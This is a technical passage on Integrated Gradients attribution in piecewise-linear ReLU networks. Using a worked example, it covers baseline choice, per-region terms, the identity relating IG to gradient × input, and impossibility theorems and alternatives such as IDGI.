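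Morasso and colleagues want the baseline to lie on the decision boundary, where the classifier scores the classes equally. They hope this will make the signs of attributions interpretable. For instance, if a larger hippocampus makes the classifier more likely to label a brain scan "healthy", the attribution should be positive. Their algorithm samples points on the boundary and picks one as the baseline for each input. So far they have tested the method on synthetic data.

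Two neutral baselines at the same distance from the input can give different attributions. Suppose an output of 0 is neutral in the worked network. The points (1, 1) and (2, 0) are then both neutral, and both are one unit from the input. IG is (1, 0) from the first and (0, 1) from the second. Morasso and colleagues therefore need a further rule for choosing among boundary points, and the attributions depend on that rule as much as on neutrality.

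*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) replaces the input baseline with a target prediction that gives every class the same probability, and moves towards it from the input step by step. Many inputs can produce that prediction, so the regions visited depend on the route. Because the route is curved, it can re-enter a region it has left, and each pass through a region needs its own displacement in the sum.

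Averaging over baselines is easiest to defend when the question compares an input with a population. Martino and Tschiatschek cite particle physics work in which averaging over background events, the ordinary collisions from which a detector must pick out a signal, gave more meaningful attributions than a zero baseline. The question there determines which baselines to use. Averaging because nobody knows which baseline to use is harder to defend, since it replaces the choice of a baseline with the choice of a distribution, as Sturmfels and colleagues acknowledge.

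Averaging attributions over baselines can also hide differences between them. In the worked network, the first feature's attribution is −1/3 with the baseline (0, 0) and 2/3 with the baseline (1, 1/2). The average is 1/6, which hides the change of sign. Reporting the spread across baselines along with the average would at least show that the attributions differ in sign.

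## What the region terms reveal about the network

IG adds up one term per segment, which loses information about the individual terms. In the worked network, with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 1), the first feature's attribution is only −1/3 because two larger terms partly cancel, −1 at the start of the path and 2/3 at the end.

The linear model 1 − x₁/6 + x₂/3 has the same outputs as the network at both ends of the path and the same IG, (−1/3, 1/3), so these values can't be used to tell the two models apart. The region terms distinguish them because the linear model has only one term.

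### Cancellation between segments

The beginning of a straight path is also a straight path, so the terms up to any crossing add up to IG at that crossing. At α = 1/2 the path has reached (1, 1/2), and the terms so far add up to (−1, 0). The remaining terms add up to (2/3, 1/3), which is IG at (2, 1) with (1, 1/2) as the baseline. The terms therefore give comparisons between several points on the path, while the usual attribution compares only its two ends.

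Reading 14,000 terms for every pixel of an image is impractical. A practical summary keeps two running totals per feature, one for positive terms and one for negative terms. These totals are 2/3 and −1 for the first feature, and 1/3 and 0 for the second. Sampled gradients can estimate both totals.

These totals do not depend on how the network implements its function, although the individual terms do. Extra crossings can split a stretch of constant gradient into several segments, but their terms all have the same sign and add up to the original term. Merging neighbouring segments with equal gradients makes the individual terms independent of the implementation too, provided the path does not run along a boundary.

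### The identity with gradient × input

The jump formula gave the difference between IG and gradient × input for an all-zero baseline, and a similar identity holds for any baseline. We can derive it by following the product g(α) ⊙ x(α), the gradient times the current point, from one end of the path to the other. Here ⊙ means feature-by-feature multiplication.

Inside segment r the gradient is constant and only the point moves. The product changes by (αᵣ₊₁ − αᵣ) g⁽ʳ⁾ ⊙ (x − x'), which is the segment's term in IG. At crossing k the point stays where it is and the gradient jumps, so the product changes by Δgᵏ ⊙ x(αₖ). Adding up all these changes gives

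g(1) ⊙ x − g(0) ⊙ x' = IG + Σₖ Δgᵏ ⊙ x(αₖ)

In the worked network the baseline is zero, so the left side is gradient × input, (1, 1) ⊙ (2, 1) = (2, 1). The gradient jumps by (2, 0) at the point (1/2, 1/4), which gives a crossing term of (1, 0). It jumps by (1, 1) at (4/3, 2/3), which gives (4/3, 2/3). The identity becomes

(2, 1) = (−1/3, 1/3) + (7/3, 2/3)

With the baseline (0, 1/2), the left side is again (2, 1), because g(0) = (−2, 0) and the baseline's first feature is zero. The left side now splits into (−4/15, 4/15) and (34/15, 11/15).

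The crossing terms do not correspond to any change in output, since f is continuous. If Δbᵏ is the change at crossing k in the constant b of the local formula g · x + b, continuity requires

Δgᵏ · x(αₖ) + Δbᵏ = 0

At each crossing, the features' crossing terms and the change in the bias therefore sum to zero. In the worked network, b is 1 on the first segment, 0 in the middle and −2 on the last. The sum is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 at the 1/4 crossing and 4/3 + 2/3 − 2 = 0 at the 2/3 crossing. Over both crossings, the bias falls by 3 and the features' terms add up to 3, so gradient × input sums to 3 even though the output has not changed.

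Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, arranges the same quantities in a "knowledge matrix" with one row per class. Each feature has a column containing gradient × input, and a last column contains b, so each row sums to that class's logit. Armenta proves that the change in this matrix between two inputs is the sum of a block that equals IG entry for entry and crossing terms whose rows sum to zero. For a single output, this is the identity above with the bias included.

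Suppose a single unit switches at a crossing. Let its pre-activation near the crossing be n · x + c, and let s be the derivative of f with respect to its output. When the unit turns on, the features' terms are s n ⊙ x(αₖ) and the bias changes by sc. The features' terms and the bias change sum to s(n · x(αₖ) + c), which is zero because the pre-activation is zero at the crossing. Armenta assumes that the path crosses boundaries one at a time and never tangentially, but the identity requires only a gradient on each side of every crossing, so it also holds when several units switch together.

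The local formula can change a lot while the output hardly changes. In the worked network, the matrix has one row, which goes from (0, 0, 1) to (2, 1, −2) while the output stays at 1. Armenta compared images with adversarial copies on three ImageNet classifiers and computed the squared ratio of the change in the logits to the change in the matrix. The median was at most 0.23, whereas changing a single pixel without leaving the region gives a ratio of exactly 1. A low ratio does not prove that crossings caused it, because features can also cancel inside one region.

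### Why IG cannot depend on one region alone

IG at an input can depend on regions far from that input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) proved in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that this is in general unavoidable for any method that gives one number per feature and accounts for the output of a piecewise-linear function.

Their proof concerns two properties. Weak dependence requires the attributions at an input to depend only on the coefficients w and the constant b of the linear region around it. Completeness, in their looser sense, requires some fixed formula that recovers the change in output from the input, the baseline, and the attributions at both. Adding up the attributions is one such formula, and it clearly conflicts with weak dependence because the attributions would be constant throughout a region in which the output varies.

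For other formulas, the proof is a counting argument. With d features, an affine function has d + 1 numbers (d coefficients and a constant) but an attribution has only d, so two different affine functions must share an attribution. The formula would then give the same outputs for both throughout the region, which is impossible because two affine functions that agree on an open region are identical.

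The counting step works only if the attribution varies continuously with w and b, an assumption Srinivas and Fleuret leave unstated. Without it, an attribution could encode two numbers in one by interleaving their digits. No attribution method in use does anything like this, so the omission matters little in practice.

The one-feature functions ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2) show the problem for a method that reports gradients. With baseline 0 and input 3, both have slope 0 at the baseline and slope 1 at the input, but the output rises by 2 for the first and by 1 for the second. No formula can recover both changes from the same slopes. IG gives 2 and 1 because it accounts for where the slope changes. The problem does not arise if the baseline and the input share a linear region, or if the network has no biases.

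Srinivas and Fleuret's own solution is to give attributions to the biases as well. Each bias gets its value times the derivative of the output with respect to it, and these attributions plus gradient × input add up to the output. At (2, 1) in the worked network, the features get 2 and 1, the biases of h₁ and the top unit get −1 each, and the bias of h₂ gets 0, for a total of 1. This method uses only the region containing the input, but it produces more attributions, and the features still get gradient × input. In the saturation example 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the outer constant 1 therefore gets an attribution of 1 and the feature gets 0.

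They also give an example in which they find IG counter-intuitive. Their function jumps, so no ReLU network can compute it, but the following one has the same formulas in the two regions that matter:

f(x) = x₁ + 3x₂ + 2 ReLU(x₁ − 1) − 2 ReLU(x₂ − 1)

When both features are below 1 the gradient is (1, 3), and when both are above 1 it is (3, 1). With baseline (0, 0), three inputs in the upper region get these attributions:

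| Input | Term from the lower region | Term from the upper region | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 3) | (1.5, 0.5) | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (2, 2) | (1, 3) | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | (1, 3) | (9, 3) | (10, 6) |

All three inputs have the same local formula, in which x₁ matters more, but the ranking of the features reverses across them. This happens because the lower region always contributes (1, 3), which favours x₂, while the upper region's term favours x₁ and grows with the distance travelled there.

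The attributions are right for the change they describe. The function is the sum of a function of x₁ and a function of x₂, so each feature's effect is unambiguous. Moving x₂ from 0 to 1.5 raises the output by 3.5, and moving x₁ by the same amount raises it by 2.5. The gradient instead measures the effect of a small further increase, which is larger for x₁ than for x₂.

### What attributions cannot say about small changes

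People often use attributions to answer questions such as whether a higher income would improve a loan applicant's score. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that complete and linear attribution methods, including IG and the Shapley-based method SHAP, can do no better than guessing on such questions.

They consider how the output behaves when one feature moves within a distance δ of its current value. A user has two candidate behaviours in mind, say rising and falling, and must choose between them from the attribution alone. The theorem makes these assumptions:

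- The method is complete for every model. It is also linear in the sense that if f is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution comes from its own function.
- The baseline's value for the feature lies outside the interval of width 2δ. If there are many baselines, some of them must lie outside it.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions with either behaviour inside the interval and suitable straight pieces outside it. Sufficiently large ReLU networks meet this condition.

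The construction needs only one feature. With baseline 0 and input 2, consider

f(x) = −x + 2 ReLU(x − 1)

and its negative, −f. Both are 0 at the baseline and 0 at the input, so completeness forces an attribution of 0 in both cases. Near the input, f rises with slope 1 and −f falls with slope −1. No rule that takes only the attribution as its input can distinguish them.

The general proof changes the function outside the interval so that its value at the baseline produces any chosen attribution. Every local behaviour is therefore compatible with every attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that, in the worst case over the models, a test's rate of correct detections is no higher than its rate of false alarms, which makes it no better than random guessing.

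The same thing happens on a small scale in the worked network. Its first feature has a negative attribution, −1/3, even though the output rises with x₁ at a rate of 1 near (2, 1).

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often attributions mislead on ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues also study random functions axⁿ − x at x = 1, where a has a standard normal distribution. They state that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time if the baseline average of xⁿ is between 1/2 and 1. Their proof drops the baseline average of x from the attribution, so the result needs a further condition. It holds if that average is zero or negative. The bound fails for n = 2 and a single baseline at 0.8, where the signs differ only about 2% of the time.

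Their experiments are more informative about practice. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets, moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and recorded how the output changed. In almost every test, IG and SHAP performed about as well as guessing at predicting the direction of the change and identifying features with a large effect. The plain gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. Numerical error may have contributed to the IG results, which used 20 samples per path, but it cannot explain the SHAP results.

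The theorem covers tests that use only the total attribution. The separate region terms contain more information. In the pair above, they are (−1, 1) for f and (1, −1) for −f. The last term, divided by the feature's change on the last segment, is the partial derivative at the input. This gives the right answer for a small change to the feature, as long as the feature differs from its baseline value and the change stays inside the input's region. But one backward pass at the input gives the same derivative without IG.

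Bilodeau and colleagues recommend evaluating the model repeatedly near the input. In one example, testing whether any of ten features can change the output by 1% takes about 20,000 evaluations. For a ReLU network, running ExactLine along a short segment on which only one feature varies gives an exact answer for that feature. In the worked network with x₂ = 1 and x₁ between 0 and 2, the result is f = |x₁ − 1|. Decreasing x₁ from 2 therefore lowers the output until x₁ reaches 1, and decreasing it further raises the output again.

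### The reply that IG describes a finite change

Defenders of IG can accept both theorems and reply that IG describes the change from one specific point to another. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) defines it this way. Morasso and colleagues likewise distinguish a feature's influence relative to a baseline from the effect of an infinitesimal perturbation. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) says the explicit baseline may be an advantage because it makes the question clear, but warns that an average state that never occurs may be a poor reference.

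In medical imaging, a natural question is how a patient's scan differs from the same scan without the disease. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proves that with a perfect disease-free version as the baseline, IG gives non-zero attributions only to diseased parts of the image. This is because IG multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its displacement from the baseline, which is zero wherever the two scans match. The result does not determine how to divide the change in the network's output among the diseased pixels.

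The reply is sound within its scope, but it also rules out many common readings of an attribution map. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which Shapley values near zero were taken to show that an eligibility criterion had no effect. A zero attribution does not justify that conclusion. In the worked network with baseline (0, 1), for instance, the first feature got 0 only because its two terms cancelled.

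### Removing the part perpendicular to the gradient

Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, argue that the terms themselves contain noise. They split each step along the path into a part parallel to the gradient and a part perpendicular to it. Moving perpendicular to the gradient does not change the output to first order, so they discard that part. If the output changes by Δf on a step with gradient g, feature i gets

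gᵢ² Δf / |g|²

instead of gᵢ times its own change. The shares gᵢ²/|g|² add up to 1, so the attributions still add up to the change in output.

In a ReLU network, one can apply this rule to whole segments, skipping those where the gradient is zero. Nothing changes on the worked network's first segment, because only the first feature has a non-zero derivative there. On the last segment, the gradient is (1, 1) and the displacement is (2/3, 1/3), which splits into a part parallel to the gradient, (1/2, 1/2), and a part perpendicular to it, (1/6, −1/6). IDGI keeps only the parallel part, which changes the total from (−1/3, 1/3) to (−1/2, 1/2).

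The perpendicular part adds nothing to the total, but it depends on how much each feature changed. For f = x₁ + x₂, moving from (0, 0) to (2, 0) changes only the first feature, and IG is (2, 0). IDGI gives (1, 1), crediting half of the output change to a feature that stayed at 0. IDGI's result also depends on units, because rescaling a feature changes its share of |g|². Calling the discarded part noise is therefore misleading if the aim is to explain the effect of each feature's change.

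The earlier example ReLU(x₁ − 0.3) − ReLU(x₂ − 0.3) is an extreme case. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) the output never changes, so IDGI gives (0, 0) and treats IG's entire attribution, (0.7, −0.7), as noise. But changing either feature alone from 0 to 1 would change the output by 0.7.

IDGI improves benchmark scores. Yang and colleagues applied it to ordinary IG and two methods that use other paths, on 11 ImageNet classifiers, and it raised the insertion score every time. For IG on InceptionV3, the score rose from 0.348 to 0.478. One possible reason is that IG multiplies each gradient by the pixel's distance from black, which favours bright pixels wherever they are, and IDGI removes that factor. The scores support using IDGI to find the pixels a classifier relies on, which is a different task from dividing up a finite change.

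### A sum over all regions

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, drop the completeness axiom. They object that the usual axioms lead to something like gradient × input. For smooth functions, they prove that an attribution satisfying completeness, linearity and two further conditions equals the gradient at any chosen point times the displacement, plus a remainder. Their bound on the remainder is proportional to the function's largest second derivative.

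They suggest extending this to ReLU networks by smoothing the kinks. However, the second derivative at a kink grows without limit as the smoothing shrinks, so the bound becomes useless. The identity above gives the actual difference between IG and gradient × input, which can be large. In the worked network, the difference is (7/3, 2/3), which is larger than IG.

Their alternative starts from simple models, functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside. One first chooses the attribution each feature should get for each box. Any continuous model is approximately a weighted sum of many such functions on small boxes, so linearity and a continuity condition then determine its attribution as an integral of the model's output over the input space. The weights μ in this integral come from the attributions chosen for the boxes and can differ for each feature and input.

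For a ReLU network on the unit cube the integral is again a finite sum:

attribution to feature j = Σ_P μ(P) × (the network's output at the centre of mass of P)

Here P runs over all the regions of the cube, and μ determines each region's weight and centre of mass. The exact sum for IG contains gradients from the regions along one line, while this sum contains outputs from regions throughout the space.

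Under one choice of weights, feature j's attribution is the average output over all values of the other features, with feature j held at its input value. For the worked network at (1, 1/2), the second feature's attribution is the average output along the line x₂ = 1/2. On the first half of that line, f = 1 − 2x₁, which is 1/2 at the centre of that half, so this half contributes 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The output is 0 on the other half. The first feature's attribution is 0 because the output is 0 everywhere on the line x₁ = 1. The attributions are therefore (0, 1/4), whereas IG from (0, 0) gives (−1, 0). The averaged attributions do not add up to the change in output, −1.

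The closed form is of little use for images because its sum runs over regions that fill a space of thousands of dimensions instead of a line. For large models, Taimeskhanov and Garreau estimate the integral by random sampling.

Their continuity condition does secure something that IG lacks: as two models' outputs become uniformly close, so do their attributions. Consider

f(x) = 100 ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 0.00005) − 100 ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.00005)

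The output always lies between 0 and 0.01, so its averages do too. But the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along the middle of a narrow strip where the gradient is (100, −100), so IG is also (100, −100). These values don't describe the effect of a finite change to either feature, since no such change, however large, moves the output by more than 0.01. The path stays in one region, so the sum has a single term, which contains the steep gradient but not the width of the strip.
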